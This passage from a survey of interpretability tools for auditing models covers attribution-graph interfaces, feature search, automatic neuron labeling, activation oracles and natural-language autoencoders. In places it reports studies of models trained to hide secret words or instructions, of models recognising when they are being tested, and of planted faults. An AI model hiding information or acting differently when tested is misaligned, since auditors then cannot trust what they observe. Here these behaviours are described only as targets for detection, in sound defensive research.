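API is the item's "a priori importance", or how important it is in general, and $D$ is its distance from the focus. The tool shows every item whose degree of interest reaches a chosen threshold. In a tree, Furnas measures distance in steps along the branches and sets importance to minus the number of steps from the top. The table applies this rule to a small invented network, with the reviewer looking at the floppy-ear neuron.

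| Item | Steps from the top | Steps from the focus | Degree of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Late layer | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| "Dog head" group in the late layer | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Floppy-ear neuron in that group (focus) | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Snout neuron in the same group | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| "Lawn" group in the late layer | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| Early layer | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| Grass neuron in the "lawn" group | 3 | 4 | −7 |
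| "Edges" group in the early layer | 2 | 5 | −7 |
| Vertical-edge neuron in that group | 3 | 6 | −9 |

With a threshold of −3, the tool shows only the floppy-ear neuron and the three items above it. Lowering the threshold to −5 adds the snout neuron, the "lawn" group and the early layer. The reviewer can now see that the early layer exists, but not what it contains.

Furnas tested fisheye views on 20 people, using an unfamiliar botanical classification. They saw two excerpts at a time and had to decide which came first in the full classification. When both excerpts were ordinary windows of 22 consecutive lines, people were right 52 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. They were right 64 percent of the time with one window and one fisheye view, and 75 percent with two fisheye views. This is good evidence that fisheye views help people tell where they are in a large structure, but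 the experiment didn't test whether the views help people find faults.

The importance score is the weak point for an auditor. The tree formula gives the grass neuron a low score because it is deep in another branch, even if it determined the model's answer. Furnas allowed designers to set each item's importance separately, so a tool could include attribution in the score. If a large attribution added 4 points, the grass neuron would rise from −7 to −3 and appear even in the smallest view.

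These scores can be fast to compute. *Efficient User Interest Estimation in Fisheye Views* (Heer and Card, 2003) describes a technique that kept interaction fluid with over 100,000 nodes. That is about the number of neurons in one GoogLeNet layer, but far fewer than the features in a large dictionary.

### Guessing what lies beneath a summary

Before opening an item, a reviewer has to guess whether it will be worth the time. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) compares people looking for information to animals looking for food, since both weigh what they might gain against the effort of getting it. People base this guess on cues, such as the text of a web link, that give off what the theory calls information scent. *Cognitive Models for Web Design* traces the idea to Furnas, who had called it "residue", and quotes a 2001 definition that calls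 the user's perception "(imperfect)".

In a display of components, labels, pictures, colors and scores provide the scent, meaning the cues reviewers use to decide what to open. Suppose a reviewer thinks a group labeled "deception" has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault and a group labeled "punctuation" has a 0.5 percent chance. If both take five minutes to read, it makes sense to open "deception" first. With a few hundred groups to choose from, the reviewer may never get to "punctuation", even though the fault could be there if the model misbehaves only when a prompt ends in two semicolons.

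### Why a photograph was called a Labrador

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* deliberately uses information scent. One of its displays draws a grid over a layer's positions and makes a cell larger if the layer responded strongly there. The tool also calculates each position's attribution to all 1,000 classes and compresses those numbers into the cell's color. Cells with similar colors tend to support similar classes, so a reviewer can see which parts of the photograph to look at before reading any numbers.

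A reviewer who wants to know which detectors led to "Labrador retriever" would use a second display, organized by channel. A session might go as follows:

1. The reviewer sees pictures of the channels that contributed most to the Labrador score, including a floppy-ear detector.
2. Hovering over that channel brings up a heat map on the photograph, which shows where the channel fired. A legend lists the classes that it supports most.
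3. Clicking on the channel brings up the channels in lower layers that contributed most to it, and those in higher layers that it supports most.
4. The reviewer opens one of the lower channels and repeats the process. The earliest layers mostly detect edges, so the trail ends there.

The heat map shows where the channel fired, which a list of channel totals leaves out. If the floppy-ear detector had fired on a cushion instead of the dog, the reviewer would notice at once. However, the heat map shows activation rather than attribution. If the channel raised the Labrador score at one position and lowered it at another, both spots would be bright, and the reviewer couldn't tell which one had raised the score.

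The session also covers very little of the network. If each click brings up ten channels per layer, a reviewer who follows one trail through three layers sees 30 channels out of perhaps 1,500. These are the most strongly linked channels on that trail, so the explanation may still be good, but the reviewer has learned almost nothing about the other channels.

### Tracing a sum through an attribution graph

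The interface that Ameisen and colleagues built for attribution graphs works in a similar way. Pruned graphs are still large, so the tool loads the details of a feature only when the reviewer asks for them. The version in circuit-tracer, which Hanna and colleagues describe, has four panes:

- the whole graph, with a control for how much of it to show
- the nodes that most affect the selected node, and those that it most affects
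- the passages that activate the selected feature most, and the tokens it promotes or suppresses
- the nodes that the reviewer has pinned, which form a smaller graph of their own

Suppose a reviewer wants to know how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. They click on the output "95" and find features for sums that end in 95. One input to these is a feature for sums that end in 5. That feature depends on another that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which traces back to features for the two digits. A separate branch estimates the size of the sum and includes a feature for sums near 92. The reviewer pins the important features, groups those that do the same job, and labels the groups. The result is a short diagram with one branch for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum.

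Ameisen and colleagues added an unusually good detail view for this task, a grid that shows how strongly a feature responds to every addition of two numbers with up to two digits. A diagonal stripe means the feature depends on the sum. The grid describes the feature's behavior on these problems completely, whereas a handful of passages can only suggest what a feature does in general.

They then tested the diagram by reversing features in the model. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the branch for the last digit weakened but the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which is the right size but has the wrong last digit, as the diagram would suggest. The researchers warned against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 is consistent with the model adding 9 to itself, but suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself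 would have produced a final 2.

Anthropic (2025) released the method as open-source software in May 2025, with a public version of the interface on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, visitors can open published graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and researchers can upload their own. People can also generate graphs for prompts they choose on several open models. A later update lets them steer single nodes and whole supernodes on the same page to test hypotheses without writing code.

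Neuronpedia has also begun to add information about attention that is missing from the original graphs. Its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, made with a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Triangles in these graphs represent parts of the attention computation, and a reviewer can open them like any other node.

### Searching by concept

In both sessions the reviewer started from an output and followed whatever led to it. Shneiderman distinguished this kind of browsing from looking for a known item. A map of the United States is useful to a tourist who wants to see what is where, but someone looking for New Orleans without knowing where it is may do better with an alphabetical list. Similarly, a reviewer who suspects something specific may want to type in a concept and get a list of features.

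Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built *ConceptViz*, a tool that lets reviewers search for features with a query. They demonstrated it on dictionaries for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, which have 16,384 features each, or about 426,000 in total. The tool stores a short description of every feature, written by a language model. It converts the query and the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar the query is to each description.

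The reviewer first has to choose a layer. The tool finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 features closest to the query. For each of these three sets, it ranks the layers by how many of the features they contain, and then it averages each layer's three ranks. A layer ranked third, first and first averages 1.67, which places it ahead of a layer ranked first, second and third, which averages 2. Averaging prevents a layer from ranking first only because it has one or two very close matches.

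In one demonstration, an expert typed "plant", accepted a more specific wording that the tool suggested, and chose the fourth layer. The layer's features appeared on a map with 10 large clusters, and zooming in split these into 30 and then 90. The expert went from a region about science to one about food, and then to a smaller one about the environment, which contained a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics".

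The detail view compares this description with the feature's behavior. It ranks sample passages twice, by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar they are to the description, and plots one ranking against the other. If the description is good, the passages lie near the diagonal. One passage activated the plant feature strongly but had little to do with the description because the "plant" in it was a factory, so the feature responds partly to the word itself.

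Finally, the expert tested the feature by giving the model a sentence about entering a beautiful garden and changing the feature's strength. Strengthening the feature made the model write more about plants, and suppressing it shifted the text toward the surroundings and the visitor's feelings.

Li and colleagues also asked 12 computer science students to try the tool. All had taken part in research on language models, and three had experience with research on explaining AI systems. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their own. They then rated ten statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for "It is easy to learn the system" to 4.67 for the statements about the workflow and about wanting to use the tool again.

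The students liked the tool, but their ratings don't show that it helped them understand the model. Li and colleagues didn't compare it with another tool, and they don't report how many students found a suitable feature or how long that took. They acknowledge that the guided tasks were meant to demonstrate the main functions and may not reflect real research.

The 2026 evaluation of SAEfarer, the tool that ranks features by a classifier's mistakes, has similar limits. The five Ph.D. students who tried it gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good", but their comments are more informative. Kerrigan and colleagues report that three of the five wanted to search for features by the words that activate them, and most wanted to see every feature active on a given text. Several also asked for the whole article instead of a snippet, because even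 with the right feature open, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong topic label in the dataset.

### How reviewers miss things

Moving from summary to detail works only if the summary at each level leads reviewers to the right branch. Suppose a reviewer needs eight steps to reach a feature, as in the earlier example, and the right heading looks like the best choice 90 percent of the time. The chance of choosing correctly all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Reviewers can go back and try another branch, but only if they notice that they are in the wrong one. If a channel's effects cancel out, or a feature falls below the graph's cutoff, the reviewer may have no reason to look for it.

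A second demonstration of ConceptViz shows how a label can mislead. An expert looking for superheroes found a suitable feature, then asked for others that were active on names like Superman and Batman. The tool returned three, in clusters labeled "technical", "medical" and "scientific", which made them look irrelevant. One did respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. But another responded to characters from entertainment franchises, including Harry Potter, but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. The expert opened it only because it was near the first feature on the map.

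Searching avoids the headings, but a search that ranks features by similarity returns a top ten for any query, even if the dictionary has no feature for the concept. As with the maps built from concept lists, reviewers also find only what they thought to ask about, so someone who searches for "deception" won't see a feature for double semicolons. They can also miss features with wrong descriptions.

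Testing the features that a search returns doesn't reveal the ones it missed. Suppose 40 features in a dictionary relate to deception, and a search finds 10 of them. If the reviewer steers with each one and all 10 behave as expected, every result is correct, but the search has still missed the other 30. The successful tests may make the search look more thorough than it was.

### Samples, flags and records

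One remedy is to inspect some components at random, whatever the overview suggests. If a share $p$ of all features would reveal a fault, the chance that a random sample of $n$ features includes at least one of them is approximately

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1 percent of the features reveal a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing the sample at half a minute per feature takes a practical two and a half hours. If the reviewer finds no faults and would have recognized one, that is fairly good evidence that fewer than 1 percent of the features reveal a fault. But with 12 million features, that could still leave nearly 120,000 that do. The reviewer would have to inspect 11.4 million features, which would take 95,000 hours, to have a 95 percent chance of finding one particular feature. Random samples can reveal common problems that the overview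 hides, but they are nearly useless for finding a single rare one.

Tools usually show the passages that activate a feature most, and these can look misleadingly consistent. For example, the strongest passages for one feature in SAEfarer were all about the Space Shuttle, but the feature also activated more weakly on the word "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space and on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. A reviewer who also looks at a few random passages from each level of activation is less likely to trust a label that fits only the strongest ones.

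Tools can also flag unusual components so that reviewers don't have to find them by luck. ConceptViz's plot flagged the passage about the factory, but only after the expert had opened the feature. A tool could run the same comparison on every feature in advance, and the overview could mark those with the worst mismatch. The 2018 article suggests also warning reviewers about attributions that depend heavily on the path used to calculate them.

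Flags may help, since in the pricing experiments a warning about an odd apartment removed most of the disadvantage of seeing a model's weights. However, someone has to decide in advance what counts as unusual, and faults that look ordinary by that measure won't be flagged. Flagging the strangest 1 percent of 12 million features would again leave 120,000 to read, so a tool would also have to rank the flags or limit them to features active on the prompts under review.

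The easiest remedy is to record what the reviewer did and didn't inspect. Shneiderman complained in 1996 that most prototypes kept no history of the user's actions. The attribution-graph interface does part of this. It lets reviewers return to nodes they have already explored, and circuit-tracer stores the pinned nodes, groups and labels in the page's web address, so a colleague can open the same diagram. But the diagram contains only what the reviewer chose to keep, so the colleague can't tell whether the reviewer examined and rejected the other nodes or never opened them.

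A fuller record would also count the nodes the reviewer didn't open. The graph for "The International Advanced Security Group" has 55 nodes at the default threshold and 236 at a looser one. A reviewer who opened 20 nodes at the default threshold could report that 35 more were on the screen and at least 181 others were hidden. A second reviewer could then start with the 35 or take a random sample of the 181. The record still couldn't list computations that the dictionary has no feature for, but it could include the share of influence that comes from error nodes.

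## Replacing components with labels and written summaries

Reviewers who search a feature dictionary or zoom in on a map mostly rely on labels to decide what to open. Writing millions of labels by hand would take too long, so language models now write most of them. Some newer tools skip the list of components and turn a model's activations directly into text.

### Scoring a label by prediction

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. One language model, the explainer, reads passages that show how active a neuron was on each token, and writes a short label. A second model, the simulator, gets only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a$ and the predicted ones $p$:

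$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar{a})(p - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum (p - \bar{p})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict them.

Suppose an invented neuron responds to "stop" when it follows "don't", and the explainer labels it "the word 'stop'". On a five-token text, the simulator might do this:

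| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Please | 0 | 0 |
| don't | 1 | 0 |
| stop | 8 | 10 |
| singing | 1 | 0 |
| yet | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 2. The numerator is 60 and the two sums under the root are 46 and 80, so the score is 60/√3,680, or 0.99. This is almost perfect, even though the label is too broad. Adding "The bus stop is closed" to the test, where the neuron is inactive throughout, lowers the score over all ten tokens to 0.63, because the simulator predicts another 10 for "stop".

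The test passages therefore determine whether the score reveals the mistake, and most of the passages normally used are ones that activate the neuron strongly. EleutherAI, a research group, uses a real feature of this kind to explain why simulation favors broad labels. The feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", so the label "stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

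Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than people's. OpenAI also described most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting".

### Better labels, chosen from many

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) raised the scores by having the explainer write 25 labels for each neuron and keeping the best one. Labels for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a label about "stability, reliability" and similar qualities scored 0.08, while one that listed the word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. But the average score levels off as the number of candidates grows, so writing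 more of them won't produce a good label for every neuron.

The team, from the research lab Transluce, automatically labeled all 458,752 neurons in the model's MLP blocks for about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each. For comparison, an expert on the team labeled 100 neurons by hand, spending 3.6 minutes on each. At that speed, a person would need about 27,500 hours to label them all. The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, and the expert's scored 0.55.

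The comparison favors the automatic labels in two ways. The explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron and the expert only about three, and the team had trained the simulator on machine-written labels. With a simulator not trained on such labels, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic labels seem about as good as an expert's by this measure, but neither set predicts the activations very well.

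Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator can learn links between a label's wording and a neuron's activations that no person would notice. The label would then score well without helping a reviewer understand the neuron.

### Labels for millions of features

Simulation takes too much compute for the largest dictionaries. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with simpler tests. In detection, a language model is given a label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. A label that lists the right words but omits their context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so the two tests together are more informative than either alone.

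Their estimates for one million features, using an open 70-billion-parameter model, show that checking the labels costs far more than writing them:

| Task | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $200 |
| Checking by detection | $5,880 |
| Checking by fuzzing | $6,760 |
| Checking by the cheapest form of simulation | $36,000 |

Scoring also cost more than labeling in a much smaller project. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs of $5 for labeling 540 features and $45 for scoring the labels. Developers therefore have a strong financial incentive to skip scoring, and reviewers should ask whether the labels they see have scores.

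Paulo and colleagues compared the automatic scores with people's ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing scores tracked the ratings most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The scores help sort good labels from bad ones, but they are a poor substitute for a person's judgment of a single label.

Some labels are so general that they hardly help. One example from Paulo and colleagues begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". This label scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing would score about 0.5.

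Even a high score can overstate how well a label works on ordinary text, because the tests contain equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the feature. In ordinary text, a feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. Suppose a label leads to the right decision on 90 percent of both kinds of passage, and a reviewer uses it to search a million passages, 100 of which activate the feature. The reviewer would find 90 of those 100 but would also pick out about 100,000 inactive ones.

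*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-prose labels with labels written in a structured language. In the paper's tests, these labels were as accurate as prose but shorter and more consistent. In user studies, they helped people form an accurate idea of what a feature does. Consistency matters when a reviewer compares many features, because two prose labels can differ in wording even when the features behave alike.

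### What words leave out

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argued against replacing components with words. A single label would merge different floppy-ear detectors, some patterns have no name, and networks might learn abstractions so foreign to people that no words could describe them. The article recommended showing a typical example in the network's own medium, such as a picture for an image network or a sound clip for an audio network.

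For a language model, the equivalent is a passage of text, and most tools show passages beside the label. But reviewers can't read passages for a million features, so they still need labels to find the relevant features. It makes sense to search by label and then use the passages to judge what a feature does.

Different detectors can get the same label, and the label's scores may not reveal this. Suppose one detector responds to short floppy ears, another to long ones and a third to very droopy ones, and all three are labeled "floppy ear". If each label is tested on the photographs that activate its detector most strongly and some random ones, all three will score well, because random photographs rarely show floppy ears. Only photographs of floppy ears that a detector doesn't respond to would show that its label is too broad. In early trials of their tool, Choi and colleagues similarly found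 that labels need to be accurate about related contexts in which a neuron is inactive.

Summarizing the labels loses more information. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), Bills and colleagues describe grouping labels with similar meanings and having GPT-4 name each group. If three detectors have the same label, this step can't separate them.

### When the examples suggest the wrong meaning

A label can also be wrong even though it fits every example that the explainer saw. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered this with BERT, an early language model. They looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in its last layer, using four collections of text. For neuron 221, three of the collections suggested three different meanings:

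- In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- In passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date.
- In novels, someone was taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

A reviewer who had seen only the Quora questions would have labeled it a song neuron with some confidence.

To find out how common this was, the researchers had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sets had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 percent of random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. They also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for random directions in BERT's activations, about as often as for neurons. A clear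 theme in the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron stands for one concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the sentence collections. Each covers a narrow range of language, and BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the top sentences from one collection tend to resemble one another whatever the neuron does. These sentences also may not activate the neuron especially strongly. In 62 percent of comparisons between two collections, the ten highest activations in one were all higher than any in the other.

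Learned features should suffer less from this problem than BERT's neurons, since they are meant to separate mixed meanings, but the choice of text still matters. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of the features in a large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never activated on a sample of ten million tokens from the web. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1 percent were inactive. They also found that labels based on the strongest examples were less accurate for weaker activations, while labels based on examples from the whole range of activations were sometimes too broad.

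Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several kinds of text. For an auditor, these should include text like the conversations under review, because a feature labeled from encyclopedia articles may respond to something else in a chat about computer code.

### Testing a label by changing the component

All these scores measure when a component is active, not what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The label "periods" fits both explanations, and only an experiment can distinguish them. If switching the neuron off makes the next word lose its capital, that supports the first explanation.

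*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons under two interpretations. The first is that the neuron is active on all text about a concept and on no other text. The second is that the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Later researchers cite the paper as evidence that such labels are often imprecise, and that high scores don't show how well a label predicts the effect of changing a neuron.

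Paulo and colleagues turned the causal test into a score. They have the model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A second language model estimates how likely a proposed description of the change is, given each continuation. Suppose it gives the description "words about reputation" a probability of 2 percent after the normal text and 8 percent after the changed text. The value for that prompt is ln(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39, and the score is the average of these values over many prompts.

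The comparison is fair only if every feature gets a change of similar strength. A strong enough change could make a model repeat the same word forever, which would be easy to describe but would reveal little about how the model normally works.

This test can explain features that ordinary labels can't. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words related to reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple theme. Its ordinary label scored only 0.6 on detection. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A tool that hides every feature with a poor label could therefore hide some whose effects are easy to understand.

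Interventions can mislead too. Switching off an important component may change little because others take over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did. Conversely, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that changing activations along an arbitrary direction can have the expected effect even though the direction doesn't play the role the experiment suggests. A successful intervention is strong evidence that a component *can* affect the output, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses it that way.

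### Asking questions about activations

Some researchers have stopped describing components one by one. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. It works as follows:

1. Run the model under review on some text and record its activations in a middle layer.
2. Give the oracle a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", along with one placeholder token for each recorded activation.
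3. Inside the oracle, add each recorded activation to the activation of its placeholder, scaled to the same length.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under review. The researchers trained it on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about text, and exercises in guessing the words before or after a passage.

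They then tried it on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, it identified a hidden instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. On one of the three tests, however, the oracle did worse than the best method that didn't use the activations, which was to have the model complete a text that began with words like "The secret is".

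These results are impressive for a tool that was not trained on activations from such models, but at 21 percent accuracy, nearly four out of five answers were wrong. The oracle was also not trained to express doubt, so it often answers even when it has little evidence. A reviewer should treat its answers as guesses to check by other means.

The oracle's answers are difficult to check because it doesn't show which activations led to them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't let reviewers drill down into the model's mechanisms. A reviewer can open a suspicious feature in an attribution graph, read its passages and switch it off, but an oracle's answer such as "the model is hiding something" comes with no component to inspect.

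Another, subtler problem is text inversion. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it. It would then reveal only what a reviewer could have learned by reading the transcript. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. When asked for facts such as the person's favorite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without training. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 percent. The oracles were therefore reading some information that was not in the text, but they missed most of it, since the open models themselves could answer over 80 percent of such questions.

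*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating oracles, and finds faults in the original training data. It proposes training on better conversations, activations from several layers, and text the model wrote itself. It predicts that the largest future gains will come from a better training task, so the 2025 accuracy figures may not be the limit of the method.

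### From activations to text and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which limits what it can learn. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using two language models. The first turns an activation into a written explanation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. As in a sparse autoencoder, training rewards accurate reconstruction, but the intermediate representation is text instead of a list of features.

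Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents written summaries as a way around the main drawback of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, their complicated output.

The researchers measure the quality of the copy by the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the copy}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

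so 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is a perfect copy. They first taught the models to work with ordinary summaries of text, which gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the explanations still leave out a fifth to two fifths of the variation.

This objective doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two models could have developed a code that carried information in sentence order or odd word choices. To check, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The copies became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning.

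The explanations have also led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the model began to write in it, as though the user were not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

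Reviewers can test an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an explanation suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from each version, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the two. The model then stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

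### Invented details

The explanations often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text didn't mention. Such claims did not become less common with more training, while the quality of the writing declined. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations.

This may be because, in training, the second model only has to get close to the right activation, and a false detail on the right subject can help it do so. The team tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the copy most, followed by deleting false claims on the right subject, then unrelated ones. These differences were too inconsistent to show whether any single claim was true.

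Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes and giving more weight to claims that appear on several neighboring tokens, because these are more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the model's input text. Reviewers mainly want to know what the model is planning or suspects, and claims about that can't be checked against the text. Repeated claims of this kind might also be more likely to be true, or they might repeat the same mistake.

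The team checked such claims indirectly in its work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They varied how likely the model should be to suspect a test, and the explanations changed as expected. For example, the explanations mentioned testing less often when the team made a scenario more realistic. This supports using the method to measure differences between groups of transcripts, but it can't confirm what the model "believed" in any one of them.

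The team sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 explanations indicated it. Under this rule, if one explanation in 1,000 indicated awareness by mistake, about 5 percent of transcripts would be counted wrongly, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ is 0.049. In a sample of ordinary coding sessions, 2 out of 50 transcripts were counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing tests.

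Plain-language explanations also leave reviewers with too much to read. The method produces a separate explanation for every token, and the one for the poem is well over 100 words long. At that length, a conversation of 1,000 tokens would produce more than 100,000 words, about as much as a novel. The researchers therefore sampled 50 tokens and had another language model read the explanations.

### Having agents read the components

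The obvious next step is to give the whole job of labeling to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would like models to form, test and revise hypotheses as an interpretability researcher would. Paulo and colleagues mention agents that already do this for neurons in image networks, running one experiment after another to refine a label.

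The argument for agents is mainly that they can review far more components than people can. A person would need about 100,000 hours to view every live feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, but at Paulo and colleagues' prices, a language model could label them all for $2,400. An agent could also compare every label with weakly activating passages, change features to see what happens, and follow leads that a tired reviewer would drop. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with access to natural-language explanations were better at finding the cause of a planted fault than agents without them.

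A reviewer who relies on an agent's report has to check that report, because like any other explanation it can leave things out, merge different components or include invented details. A second language model is a limited safeguard. If the explainer, the simulator and the agent were all trained on similar text, they may make the same mistake about a feature, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

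Checking a report can still take much less time than producing it, as long as each claim comes with evidence. A claim like "the model recognizes tests" is hard to check by itself, but easier if the agent lists the features involved, shows passages that activate them strongly and weakly, and reports how the output changed when it switched them off. A reviewer who needed ten minutes per claim could check 60 randomly chosen claims in ten hours. If all 60 were right, the reviewer could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the agent's claims were wrong.

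This procedure misses faults the agent failed to report. Reviewing a random sample of the components the agent dismissed would catch only common faults, so it also makes sense to run the agent on models with known faults and count how many it finds. A good result would justify some trust in the agent, but mainly for the kinds of faults included in the test.

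## Whether these tools help people audit models

The most direct way to test an auditing tool is to plant a hidden fault in a model and count how often auditors find it with and without the tool. These tests take a lot of work, and many studies have measured something easier.

### Four outcomes

Studies of these tools measure at least four outcomes:

- whether people like the tool
- whether they can predict the model's output
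- whether they find a planted fault
- whether they correctly report that a model has no fault

The ConceptViz evaluation measured only whether people liked the tool. The experiment with 481 people measured whether they could recognize what activates a component, which is more basic than what the other evaluations measured.

Someone can predict a model's behavior well and still miss a flaw in it. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, a person who assumes it always behaves well will be right 99.9 percent of the time. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the weights of a two-input model helped people predict its outputs but made them worse at correcting its worst mistake.

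Auditors also need to clear sound models, since an auditor who calls every model faulty will catch every faulty one. Suppose 10 of 100 models are faulty. Without a tool, auditors flag 6 of the faulty models and 5 of the sound ones, so 6 of 11 flags are correct. With the tool, they flag 8 faulty models and 27 sound ones, so 8 of 35 flags are correct. A study that included only the faulty models would show the tool raising the success rate from 60 to 80 percent.

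### Cues that nobody had mentioned

Image classifiers often rely on spurious cues, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. If the X-rays of young children all carry one hospital's tag, a model may learn to estimate age from the tag. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people notice when a model relies on such cues.

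They trained image classifiers after adding a cue (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into that class, and as sound if every cue moved fewer than 10 percent.

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues. People saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: highlighted pixels, scores for how much a class depends on named concepts, or the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

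| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

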